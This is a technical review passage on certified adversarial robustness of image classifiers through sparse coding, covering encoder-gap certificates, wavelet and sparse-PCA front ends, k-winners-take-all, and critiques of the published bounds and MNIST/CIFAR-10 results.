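Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, apply a linear classifier to the lasso code and train it together with the dictionary. Their guarantees cover perturbations v with ℓ2 norm at most ν.

Let r = x − Dφ(x) be the part of the input that the code does not reconstruct. At the lasso solution, |Dᵢᵀr| equals λ for every atom with a non-zero coefficient and is at most λ for the others. The slack λ − |Dᵢᵀr| measures how far an unused atom is from entering the code. The encoder gap τₛ(x) is the (s + 1)-th smallest slack among the p atoms. If it is positive, at least p − s atoms have a zero coefficient and a slack of at least τₛ(x). Mehta and Gray introduced this quantity in 2013 to study sparse coding without an attacker.

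Sulam and colleagues prove that these p − s atoms stay out of the code if τₛ > 2ν. In their proof, the perturbation can change an atom's correlation with r by up to ν directly, and by up to another ν by changing the reconstruction.

A geometric argument removes the factor of 2. The lasso residual r is the closest point to x in the set of vectors whose correlation with every atom is at most λ in magnitude. This set is convex, and projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them farther apart, so moving x by ν moves r by at most ν. Since each atom has length 1, no slack falls by more than ν, and the condition τₛ > ν is enough.

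This guarantee is weaker than the one from the SNR condition, which fixes the exact support. Here the other s atoms may enter or leave the code, and the defender knows only that no atom outside that group will appear in it.

### From the gap to a certificate

The classifier's score changes by wᵀ(φ(x + v) − φ(x)). Both codes use only the same s atoms, so their difference has at most s non-zero coefficients. Let ηₛ be the RIP constant of the dictionary, the largest fraction by which D changes the squared length of an s-sparse code. Because the reconstruction moves by at most ν, the code moves by at most ν/√(1 − ηₛ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the score then moves by at most ‖w‖₂ν/√(1 − ηₛ). For an input with margin m, no ℓ2 attack can change the label if

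ν < min(τₛ/2, m√(1 − ηₛ)/‖w‖₂)

With several classes, m is the top score minus the second-highest score, and the largest distance between any two classes' weight vectors replaces ‖w‖₂. By the argument above, τₛ can replace τₛ/2.

Computing ηₛ exactly is generally intractable, so Sulam and colleagues use the Babel function instead. The Babel function is the largest total correlation between one atom and any s − 1 others, and it is at most (s − 1)μ.

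In the three-atom example, let w = (1, −3, 1), b = 0 and the true label be +1. The code (0, 0, 0.8) gives a margin of 0.8. The residual is 0.2D₃, so the slacks are 0.08, 0.04 and 0.

| s | Gap | Limit from the margin | Published radius | Radius without the factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Setting s = 2 lets D₂ enter the code and doubles the radius, even though D₂ and D₃ are strongly correlated. There is no certificate with s = 3, because three atoms in two dimensions are linearly dependent and η₃ is at least 1. The nearest input that gets the other label is 0.19 away, so the certificate is valid but conservative.

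### When a positive gap exists

The appendix of the 2020 paper covers inputs made of at most k atoms plus noise of length ν. For k < (1 + 1/μ)/3 and λ = 4ν, it derives a gap of at least (4 − 7.5μ)ν for s > k. The derivation omits the noise's correlation with the unused atoms and a factor of k from summing the errors in k coefficients. Including both lowers the bound to (3 − 7.5kμ)ν. For μ = 0.054, the condition allows k = 6, and the guaranteed gap drops from 3.6ν to 0.57ν. This is still positive, but too small to guarantee stability against a perturbation as large as the noise.

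No dictionary with 120 atoms in 100 dimensions can meet the condition when k is above 8, but the paper's synthetic illustration of the gap uses k = 15. A defender should therefore measure the gap, because measuring it requires no assumption about how the images were generated.

### Measuring the gap

Standard lasso software stops at an approximate solution, while the definition of the gap relies on the exact one. Sulam and colleagues handle this by using an iterative solver only to find the support S, and then solving for the coefficients directly. For each image, a defender can proceed as follows:

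1. Run the solver to find S and the signs of its coefficients, then compute z_S = (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹(D_Sᵀx − λ·sgn(z_S)).
2. Compute r and check that the signs are unchanged and that no atom's correlation with r exceeds λ in magnitude. If either check fails, the support is wrong and the solver needs more iterations.
3. Sort the slacks. The (s + 1)-th smallest is τₛ.
4. Calculate the certificate for each s from the size of S upward, and keep the largest radius.

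The last step can avoid the Babel function, which gives no useful bound once it reaches 1. After sorting the slacks, the defender knows which s atoms may be active for this image, and the bound only has to hold for those atoms. The defender can therefore replace √(1 − ηₛ) with the smallest singular value of the matrix formed by those atoms. This value is never smaller than √(1 − ηₛ), and ordinary software computes it quickly.

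The deployed system must also use the exact code. If it stops the solver early, the classifier receives a different code from the one the certificate covers, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Choosing the sparsity penalty

No slack can exceed λ, so the published radius is at most λ/2. A larger λ raises this limit but also shrinks the coefficients, which usually reduces the margins. If λ is at least as large as every atom's correlation with x, the code is zero and the classifier has no nonzero features to use.

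Both effects appear in the three-atom example. The coefficient on D₃ is 1 − λ, and the gap for s = 2 is 0.4λ. Without the factor of 2, the radius is 0.08 at λ = 0.2 and peaks at about 0.10 near λ = 0.25. For larger λ, the margin is the tighter limit, and the radius falls to 0.07 at λ = 0.5.

On real data, a larger λ also removes detail that separates the classes, so clean accuracy falls. A sensible way to choose λ is to retrain with several values and compare the share of validation images that each classifier both labels correctly and certifies at the budget of interest. The smallest gap in the dataset is a poor guide because one unusual image can determine it.

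### Certified accuracy in the experiments

The synthetic tests use 120 atoms in 100 dimensions with μ = 0.054. In the first test, Sulam and colleagues draw sparse inputs, label them with a random linear classifier, and discard those with margins below 0.05, so the classifier is perfectly accurate. They attack it with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated steps along the gradient while keeping the perturbation within a budget. The attack changes no predicted labels at budgets up to the smallest certified radius, and lowers accuracy only at noticeably larger ones. For data that no classifier separates perfectly, they pick a margin that 75% of validation inputs reach, and certify that accuracy stays at 75% or more up to the corresponding radius.

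The MNIST test compares the certificate with randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common prediction. The researchers trained models with λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.3 and plotted certified accuracy on 200 test images. They describe the two methods as comparable but give no table of values. At an accuracy near 80%, 200 images leave a sampling error of about 5 or 6 percentage points, so the test could not establish a small difference between the methods.

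Smoothing works with any classifier, but it needs many evaluations per image, and its guarantee has a small chance of failing, 0.01% in this test. It also needs a separate smoothed model for each noise level. The sparse-coding certificate is deterministic and takes little computation once the code is known.

This experiment provides little evidence about overcomplete dictionaries, because its dictionary has only 256 atoms for 784 pixels. Training also penalises the difference between DᵀD and the identity, which pushes the atoms toward being orthonormal. This penalty cannot reach zero for an overcomplete dictionary, but if the 256 atoms here became exactly orthonormal, the encoder would reduce to soft-thresholding in a learned, incomplete basis.

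The certificates are also small when converted to ℓ∞ budgets. The theory assumes inputs of ℓ2 length at most 1, and the published certificates reach at most 0.10 for λ = 0.2 and 0.15 for λ = 0.3. If every digit is scaled to length 1, these correspond to 0.94 and 1.4 for a typical digit with pixels from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε on 784 pixels can have ℓ2 length 28ε, because of the same √N factor that limited recovery. The certificates therefore cover ε up to about 0.03 and 0.05 at best, whereas the front-end tests used 0.1 and 0.125.

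### The bound on robust generalisation

A certificate concerns one input. Sulam and colleagues also bound how much worse the classifier can do on new data than on its training data when an attacker perturbs both. Up to logarithmic factors, the difference in average worst-case loss is at most

b√((d + 1)p/n)

Here b is the largest possible loss, d the number of input entries, p the number of atoms and n the number of training examples (m in the paper). The bound holds with high probability over the draw of the training examples. It requires every training example to have an encoder gap above 2ν at the same s, so a single image with a small gap can rule out a useful budget. The proof uses half the examples to fit the dictionary and the other half to estimate how often new inputs will have a large enough gap.

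The number of examples needed also depends on the gap that remains after subtracting 2ν. With λ = 0.2, ν = 0.05 and 1 − ηₛ = 0.5, a smallest gap of 0.15 leaves 0.05 and requires about 14,000 examples. A smallest gap of 0.11 leaves only 0.01 and requires about 360,000, six times the size of the MNIST training set.

For the MNIST model, (d + 1)p is 785 × 256 = 200,960. With all 60,000 training images and b = 1, the formula gives 1.8, or 6.8 with the main logarithm included. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound provides no information. Reducing the main term to 0.1 would take about 450 million images. The bound becomes informative for small inputs. With 8 × 8 images, 128 atoms and ten million independent examples, the same term is about 0.13.

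The attack budget contributes little to this failure. It enters the explicit bound through a term proportional to (1 + ν)²/n, which is tiny at these sample sizes. The number of parameters in the dictionary contributes the most, and would do so even without an attacker.

### What later work relaxes

*Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (Muthukumar and Sulam, 2022) drops the requirement that the code come from a lasso. It allows any encoder that keeps some group of outputs at zero near the input while the others change at a limited rate. The 2020 certificate is one special case. Another is a layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their weighted input plus bias is negative. The slack of an inactive neuron is the Euclidean distance the input must move to switch it on, |wᵢᵀx + bᵢ|/‖wᵢ‖₂. Dividing by ‖wᵢ‖₁ instead gives the ℓ∞ distance, so the method also covers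 ℓ∞ attacks.

Muthukumar and Sulam's generalisation bound replaces the worst-case sensitivity of the whole model with a smaller value measured on the data, but it needs a second, unlabelled sample as large as the training set. The bound still depends on the number of parameters, and they call it vacuous when parameters far outnumber training examples.

The fixed sparse principal components of Steunou and colleagues need no gap condition. The resulting certificates are exact for both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, with two or more classes, but the defender must use the same atoms for every image.

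*Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks* (Kouni, 2025) also uses overcomplete representations, but to reconstruct a signal from incomplete measurements. An unfolding network turns each step of an iterative sparse-recovery algorithm into a layer and learns the sparsifying transform. Kouni assumes bounded outputs and a loss gradient that never becomes too small, instead of an encoder gap. The resulting bound grows roughly as √(NL·log(1 + ε)), where N is the number of rows in the transform, L the number of layers and ε the ℓ2 budget.

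This bound covers only the fast gradient sign method adapted to Euclidean budgets. One gradient step need not find the strongest attack on a nonlinear network, so the result doesn't bound the true worst-case error. In the experiments, networks with larger N held up better as attacks grew stronger, and the overcomplete network outperformed one with an orthogonal transform in every comparison. The bound rises with N because it limits the difference between training and test error, not the error itself, so it can't explain why the extra atoms helped. The experiments also measured reconstruction error rather than classification.

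## Carrying the defence to deep networks

The attenuation formula ε‖Pw‖₁ requires a fixed weight vector w. A neural network has no such vector, but standard image networks are exactly linear within a small region around almost every input. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues use this property to extend the sparsifying front end to deep networks.

### The locally linear model

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes a weighted sum of its inputs, subtracts a bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take a network with one hidden layer, where unit i has weights wᵢ and bias bᵢ, and the output layer multiplies the unit's result by vᵢ before adding everything up. The units that are off contribute nothing, and each unit that is on contributes a linear function of the input. As long as no unit switches, the score is therefore

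y = w(x)ᵀx − b(x)

where w(x) is the sum of vᵢwᵢ over the units that are on, and b(x) is the sum of vᵢbᵢ over the same units. Deeper networks have the same form, because convolution and average pooling are linear and max-pooling is just another kind of switch.

A perturbation e that switches some of the units changes the score by

w(x)ᵀe + Σ vᵢ|wᵢᵀ(x + e) − bᵢ|

where the sum covers only the units that switch. The first part is the distortion of a linear classifier with weights w(x). The second part corrects it for the switches. (Gopalakrishnan and colleagues put the weights after the attack, w(x + e), in the first part. The total is the same, but a defender knows only w(x) in advance.)

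With a front end and a stable support, the network receives Px + Pe. The first part of the change in output is at most ε‖Pw‖₁, with w evaluated at Px. The linear analysis applies to this part but not to the second.

A network with two inputs shows how much the second part can matter. Let h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5) and y = h₂ − 5h₁. At x = (0.8, 0.1), the first unit is off and the second outputs 0.2, so y = 0.2 and w(x) = (1, −1). The linear analysis gives a safe budget of 0.2/2 = 0.1. At ε = 0.08, the strongest attack under this analysis lowers x₁ and raises x₂, which leaves a score of 0.04. But raising both inputs by 0.08 switches the first unit on and reduces the score to −0.1. The true safe budget is 0.07.

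Still, a ReLU switch never makes the score jump, because the unit's output is zero at the moment it switches. The score can jump when the front end's support changes and a discarded coefficient replaces a retained one.

### The switching theorem

If few units switch, the linear part dominates the distortion. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect for small attack steps, since iterative attacks spend their budget a little at a time. They assume that:

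- the input has length 1, and its largest entry shrinks to zero as the number of entries N grows;
- each unit's weights are independent draws with mean zero and variance σᵢ²;
- the number of units grows with N;
- the step budget δ is below |bᵢ|/‖wᵢ‖₁ by at least a fixed constant C, for every unit.

The theorem then implies that, with probability approaching 1, the share of units that a step cannot switch approaches 100%. The proof uses a central limit theorem to show that the weighted sum wᵢᵀx is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation σᵢ. One step can shift this sum by at most δ‖wᵢ‖₁, and the bias exceeds that bound by at least C‖wᵢ‖₁. Since ‖wᵢ‖₁ grows in proportion to N, the sum is almost never close enough to the bias for the step to switch the unit.

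The paper calls its assumptions "mild", but its result follows almost entirely from the last one, which requires every bias to grow in proportion to N while the standard deviation of wᵢᵀx stays at σᵢ. The bias alone then determines each unit's state. Units with large positive biases are off for almost every input, those with large negative biases are on, and the network is practically a single linear classifier. Reading C as a factor that multiplies the ratio, instead of a constant subtracted from it, wouldn't avoid this problem, because the last step of the proof still needs |bᵢ| − δ‖wᵢ‖₁ to grow without limit relative to σᵢ.

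A calculation with random weights gives a better reason to expect few switches in a small step. If a unit has zero bias and random Gaussian weights unrelated to the perturbation, it switches with probability arctan(‖e‖₂/‖x‖₂)/π. For a typical MNIST digit of length 9.4, a step of 0.01 in every pixel has length 0.28 and switches about 1% of such units. A full perturbation with ε = 0.2 has length 5.6 and switches about 17%. A real attack does depend on the weights, because w(x) is a combination of them, but each unit in a wide layer contributes only a little.

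This estimate agrees with Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' observations. In their four-layer network, the average share of units that switched at each step of δ = 0.01 stayed relatively small throughout a 1,000-step attack. But an attacker can reach ε = 0.2 in only 20 such steps in the same direction, and the switches add up. By then w(x + e) may be quite different from w(x), so ε‖Pw‖₁ computed at the clean image does not bound the total distortion.

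A defender also cannot get a useful certificate by requiring that no unit switches. Among 1,000 random units with zero bias, the one closest to switching needs an ℓ∞ perturbation of only about 0.00002, far less than one grey level. A safer bound allows for switches by using the fact that a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does. With a stable support, the distortion is therefore at most ε times the sum of |vᵢ|‖Pwᵢ‖₁ over all units. This bound ignores cancellation between units. Without a front end, for 1,000 random units of which half are on, it is about 45 times larger than ε‖w(x)‖₁.

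### Results on MNIST

The main test uses all ten digits and a network with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers of 1,000 units. The front end keeps about 27 of the 784 coefficients (3.5%) of a Coiflet-1 wavelet transform, and the researchers retrained the network on sparsified images. The attack budget is ε = 0.2, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Attack | No front end | Front end |
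|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31% | 98.97% |
| Fast gradient sign method, one step | 42.01% | 85.35% |
| Locally linear, one step | 28.43% | 78.27% |
| Iterative fast gradient sign | 6.34% | 74.97% |
| Iterative locally linear | 7.36% | 74.38% |
| Iterative fast gradient sign with momentum | 6.99% | 73.55% |
| Projected gradient descent, 100 random restarts | 5.12% | 61.04% |

The locally linear attack treats each wrong class as a separate two-class problem. For each one, it calculates the perturbation that would most raise that class's score relative to the true class, and it uses the most damaging of these. The fast gradient sign method follows the gradient of the training loss, which combines all the wrong classes, weighted by their predicted probabilities. The two attacks are identical when there are only two classes.

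The front end lowers clean accuracy by 0.34 percentage points and clearly makes the network harder to attack, but accuracy under attack falls from 85% to 61% as the attacks improve. An earlier workshop version by Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, which used a different wavelet, reported 84.04% accuracy under a one-step white-box attack at the larger budget of 0.25. The drop to 61% at a smaller budget suggests that the earlier figure was high mostly because the attack was weak.

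Random restarts matter more than extra steps. Accuracy levelled off at about 75% under the iterative fast gradient sign method, run with different step sizes and up to 1,000 steps, with the identity replacing the front end's gradient. With the same gradient substitute, 100 steps of size 0.05 and 100 random starting points, accuracy fell to 64.62%, so the earlier runs had been getting stuck before they found the worst case.

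In the two-input network, for example, the gradient from the clean input always points toward lower x₁ and higher x₂, so the attack ends at a score of 0.04 however many steps it takes. A random starting point within ε = 0.08 has a 7% chance of switching the first unit on, and from there the gradient leads straight to the successful perturbation. With 100 random restarts, at least one will almost certainly succeed.

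Stronger attacks widen the gap between the theory and the results because the theory describes small steps that leave the front end's support and most of the ReLU units unchanged, while a random start can change many of them at once. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues attribute the extra damage to ReLU switches. Swaps in the support could also contribute, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Repeating the attack with the support fixed to that of the clean input could separate them.

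Even 61.04% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The researchers ran projected gradient descent with three ways of calculating the front end's gradient: the identity, the projection onto the retained atoms, and a projection recomputed as the support changes. Accuracy under these attacks was 64.62%, 65.48% and 61.04% respectively, and the table lists the lowest. An image classified correctly under the third attack may be misclassified under one of the others, so counting only the images classified correctly under all three could give a lower figure.

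### Comparison with adversarial training

A later version of the paper by Gopalakrishnan and colleagues compares the front end with adversarial training and two provable defences. One provable defence uses linear programming to bound the effect of an attack, and the other uses semidefinite programming, a related optimisation method. The table gives accuracy under attack on MNIST at three increasing budgets, with certified accuracy in brackets.

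| Defence | Smallest budget | ε = 0.2 | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsifying front end | 92.18% | 61.04% | 13.15% |
| Adversarial training | 95.83% | 92.95% | 90.57% |
| Linear programming | 97.33% (96.33%) | – | 86.21% (54.34%) |
| Semidefinite programming | 88.00% (65.00%) | – | – |

At the smallest budget, the linear-programming defence guarantees 96.33% accuracy against every attack within the budget, while the front end's 92.18% covers only the attacks that the researchers tried. The paper nevertheless describes the front end as competitive at this budget. At the largest budget, the front end offers almost no protection, although the linear-programming defence reduces clean accuracy to 88.84%.

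The front end's advantage is that it takes less computation than adversarial training. Adversarial training generates an attack for every batch of training images, which slows training roughly in proportion to the number of attack steps. The front end needs one transform per image and ordinary training.

Combining the front end with adversarial training gave 80.07% accuracy at ε = 0.2, better than the front end alone but worse than the 92.95% from adversarial training alone. The combination did help when the attack was stronger than the one used in training, giving 69.04% in one test compared with 35.65% for adversarial training alone. This could help a defender who can't predict the attacker's budget, although training at a larger budget may be simpler.

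The later version also tests a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 photographs. The front end separates brightness from colour and keeps a larger share of the brightness coefficients, because people are less sensitive to fine detail in colour.

| Defence | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.11% | 11.32% |
| Front end | 62.30% | 39.60% |
| Adversarial training | 88.63% | 66.82% |
| Front end and adversarial training | 88.02% | 67.21% |

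Used alone, the front end keeps 3.5% of the brightness coefficients and 1% of the colour coefficients. Clean accuracy falls by almost 29 points, so photographs evidently need many more coefficients than digits do. In the combined defence, the front end keeps 50% and 25%, which removes little of an attack. Even with random weights and evenly spread atoms, a fraction √(K/N) of the distortion remains, or 71% when half the coefficients are kept. The combined defence beats adversarial training by 0.39 points, or 39 of 10,000 test images, which could easily be chance.

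### Selecting the largest values in every layer

The front end selects coefficients once, whereas k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) makes a similar selection in every layer. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) replace the ReLUs with k-WTA and set k to a fixed fraction γ of each layer's width. In their tests, γ = 0.1 worked best.

The two defences look alike but rely on opposite properties. The SNR condition is meant to ensure that no allowed perturbation changes which coefficients the front end keeps. Xiao and colleagues want the selection to change under almost any perturbation, so that the score jumps constantly as the input changes and an attacker can't follow its gradient. They describe the aim as making adversarial examples "evasive rather than eliminated".

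They prove that a sufficiently wide random layer changes its selection under every perturbation above a given relative size β. (Here β is the squared length of the perturbation's part perpendicular to the input, divided by the squared length of the input.) For m inputs, the required width is proportional to

(m/γβ)·log(m/γβ)

With 784 inputs, γ = 0.1 and perturbations 3% as long as the image, this expression is about 140 million, not counting an unspecified constant factor. Real layers are far narrower, though they may still often change which units they select. A second theorem explains why training works despite the jumps. In a very wide layer, different training images activate separate sets of units, so adjusting the weights for one image hardly affects the others.

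Neither theorem limits how many adversarial examples exist, and Tramèr and colleagues used a gradient-averaging attack to find them for nearly every image. The table compares their results with the lowest accuracy in the original tests, all on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

| Network | Clean | Original tests | Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 92.9% | 0% | – |
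| k-WTA | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| ReLU, adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.6% | – |
| k-WTA, adversarial training | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

The last row shows the most serious failure. Adversarial training gave the ordinary network substantial robustness, at least against the attacks in the original tests, and adding k-WTA removed nearly all of it. Adversarial training needs successful attacks to train on, and the misleading gradients kept both the training procedure and the original evaluation from finding them.

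In the original results, the adversarially trained ReLU network's accuracy ranged from 43.6% to 46.8% across four white-box attacks, while the k-WTA version's ranged from 50.7% to 70.4% across the same four. When results differ this much between attacks that normally perform similarly, a tester should suspect that some of the attacks are failing for technical reasons. Xiao and colleagues also used only 20 to 40 steps and no repeated runs, and their black-box tests relied on transferring attacks from other networks, which is often a weak method.

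### Sparse-coding layers

Another approach makes each layer compute a sparse code, as the lasso encoder does for a learned dictionary. An ordinary ReLU layer is already a crude version of this. If the code's coefficients can't be negative, one step of a standard lasso solver, starting from zero with a step size of 1, gives

z = ReLU(Dᵀx − λ)

The first sparse-coding step is a ReLU layer whose weights are the atoms and whose bias is set by the sparsity penalty λ. Later steps subtract the part of the input that the current code already reconstructs, so overlapping atoms stop responding to the same content.

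For example, with the earlier atoms D₁ = (1, 0), D₂ = (0, 1) and D₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and with x = D₃ and λ = 0.2, the single layer outputs (0.4, 0.6, 0.8), while the full lasso code is (0, 0, 0.8). If an attacker adds a small perturbation of length ν along D₃, the lasso code moves by only ν, while the layer's output moves by 1.41ν because all three units respond.

*Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2020) argues generally for this design because feed-forward layers can amplify input errors, while an iterative sparse code can be provably insensitive to them. The protection depends on the dictionary's mutual coherence, which is high in this example. For an input whose code uses both D₂ and D₃, a perturbation of length ν can move the lasso code by up to 2.24ν, which is worse than the single layer. Iterating the code therefore helps only if atoms that are active together are not too similar.

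In a deep network, bounding each layer separately also isn't enough, because the bounds multiply. If every layer can amplify a perturbation by a factor of 1.41, ten layers can amplify it 32-fold. *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* cites earlier work that treats the parameters of all the layers as one large structured dictionary and measures its coherence. That work links lower coherence to the better generalisation of deeper networks and networks with skip connections (links that carry a layer's output past later layers). A certificate for a particular image would still need an encoder gap and a margin, as in the single-layer case.

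### Rounding the retained coefficients

The original front end lets an attacker shift every coefficient it keeps, and the network results suggest how much damage those shifts can do. *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks*, by Bakiskan, Cekic, Sezer and Madhow, describes a rounding front end that prevents these shifts. It uses an overcomplete patch dictionary and needs only clean images for training.

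Rounding to +1 or −1 makes the linear part of the distortion zero, so all the damage comes from switches, the reverse of the locally linear case. Each switch can also do more damage, because a coefficient that barely qualifies enters the code at full magnitude.

The gradient through the rounding step is also zero almost everywhere, so attacks that follow the exact gradient fail. Their failure is not evidence of robustness, as k-WTA showed. A tester needs a smooth substitute for both the selection and the rounding, and also an attack that uses only the network's outputs. For a theoretical guarantee, the gap between the last coefficient kept and the first one dropped matters even more than before.

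### Sparse and ordinary principal components

Steunou and colleagues returned to a linear front end in September 2025. They compared ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) with sparse PCA, each followed by a small network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 ReLUs. On MNIST, each sparse component used 39 of the 784 pixels, or about 5%. They kept between 100 and 200 components and trained a separate network for each setting. They also tested the task of telling aeroplanes from frogs in greyscale CIFAR-10 images, with 10,000 images for training and 2,000 for testing.

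On MNIST, under a one-step ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1, accuracy was below 80% with ordinary PCA and above 95% with sparse PCA. At ε = 0.2, accuracy was about 70% with sparse PCA and close to chance with ordinary PCA. Steunou and colleagues report an even clearer difference under iterative attacks. Sparse PCA also did better on the photographs, but only slightly under Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients.

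The comparison is more trustworthy than the k-WTA tests because the components are fixed, so the front end has no discontinuous step that could make an attacker's gradients misleading. But the study ran projected gradient descent for 40 steps and doesn't mention multiple restarts, which exposed the weakness of the wavelet front end. It also has no adversarially trained baseline. In the earlier wavelet tests, an adversarially trained network kept 92.95% accuracy at ε = 0.2 under 100 restarts, compared with about 70% in this study under a single-step attack. The networks differ, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that ordinary PCA is a weak baseline.

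### Does sparsity enlarge the certificate?

Steunou and colleagues explain their results with the ℓ∞ certificate given earlier, m/‖Wᵀu‖₁, where W has one component per row and u holds the linear classifier's weights. They argue that zeros in W reduce ‖Wᵀu‖₁ and so enlarge the certified radius.

Sparsity shrinks the denominator for a single component. A component of length 1 has an ℓ1 norm of 28 if spread evenly over 784 pixels, and 6.2 if spread evenly over 39. With many components, this advantage can disappear. The paper bounds ‖Wᵀu‖₁ by ‖u‖₂ times the sum of the lengths of W's columns, one column per pixel. Both versions of PCA, as the paper defines them, give every row length 1, so the squared column lengths add up to the number of components. If 200 components together cover the pixels evenly, the column lengths sum to √(784 × 200) = 396, whether each component is sparse or dense. Sparsity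 improves this bound only if the components together concentrate on fewer pixels.

For ℓ2 attacks, the corresponding bound can even get worse. It depends on the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. This factor is exactly 1 for ordinary PCA, whose components are perpendicular, and at least 1 for sparse components of length 1, which may not be perpendicular.

Sparsity changes the margin as well as the norm. Suppose two classes have means of 0.1 and −0.1 in each of 100 pixels, and a classifier uses a single component with a threshold of zero. A dense component with entries of 0.1 gives an average margin of 1 and has an ℓ1 norm of 10. A sparse component with entries of ½ on four pixels gives an average margin of 0.2 and has an ℓ1 norm of 2. The average radius is 0.1 in both cases because sparsity divides both the margin and the norm by five.

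Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every pixel favours the dense component. Both components pass on noise of the same size, but the sparse one has a much smaller margin. At ε = 0.05, the dense classifier's robust error is practically zero, while the sparse one's is 15.9%. The result reverses if only those four pixels differ between the classes. The dense component then has an average margin of 0.04 and an average radius of 0.004, while the sparse component's average radius is 0.1.

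Steunou and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity doesn't by itself guarantee larger margins, but say that margins remained competitive in practice. Their experiments used nonlinear classifiers, so the exact certificates don't apply to the accuracies they report. A direct test would put a linear classifier on each set of components and count the test images with m > ε‖Wᵀu‖₁. This takes one matrix multiplication per classifier and doesn't require running an attack.
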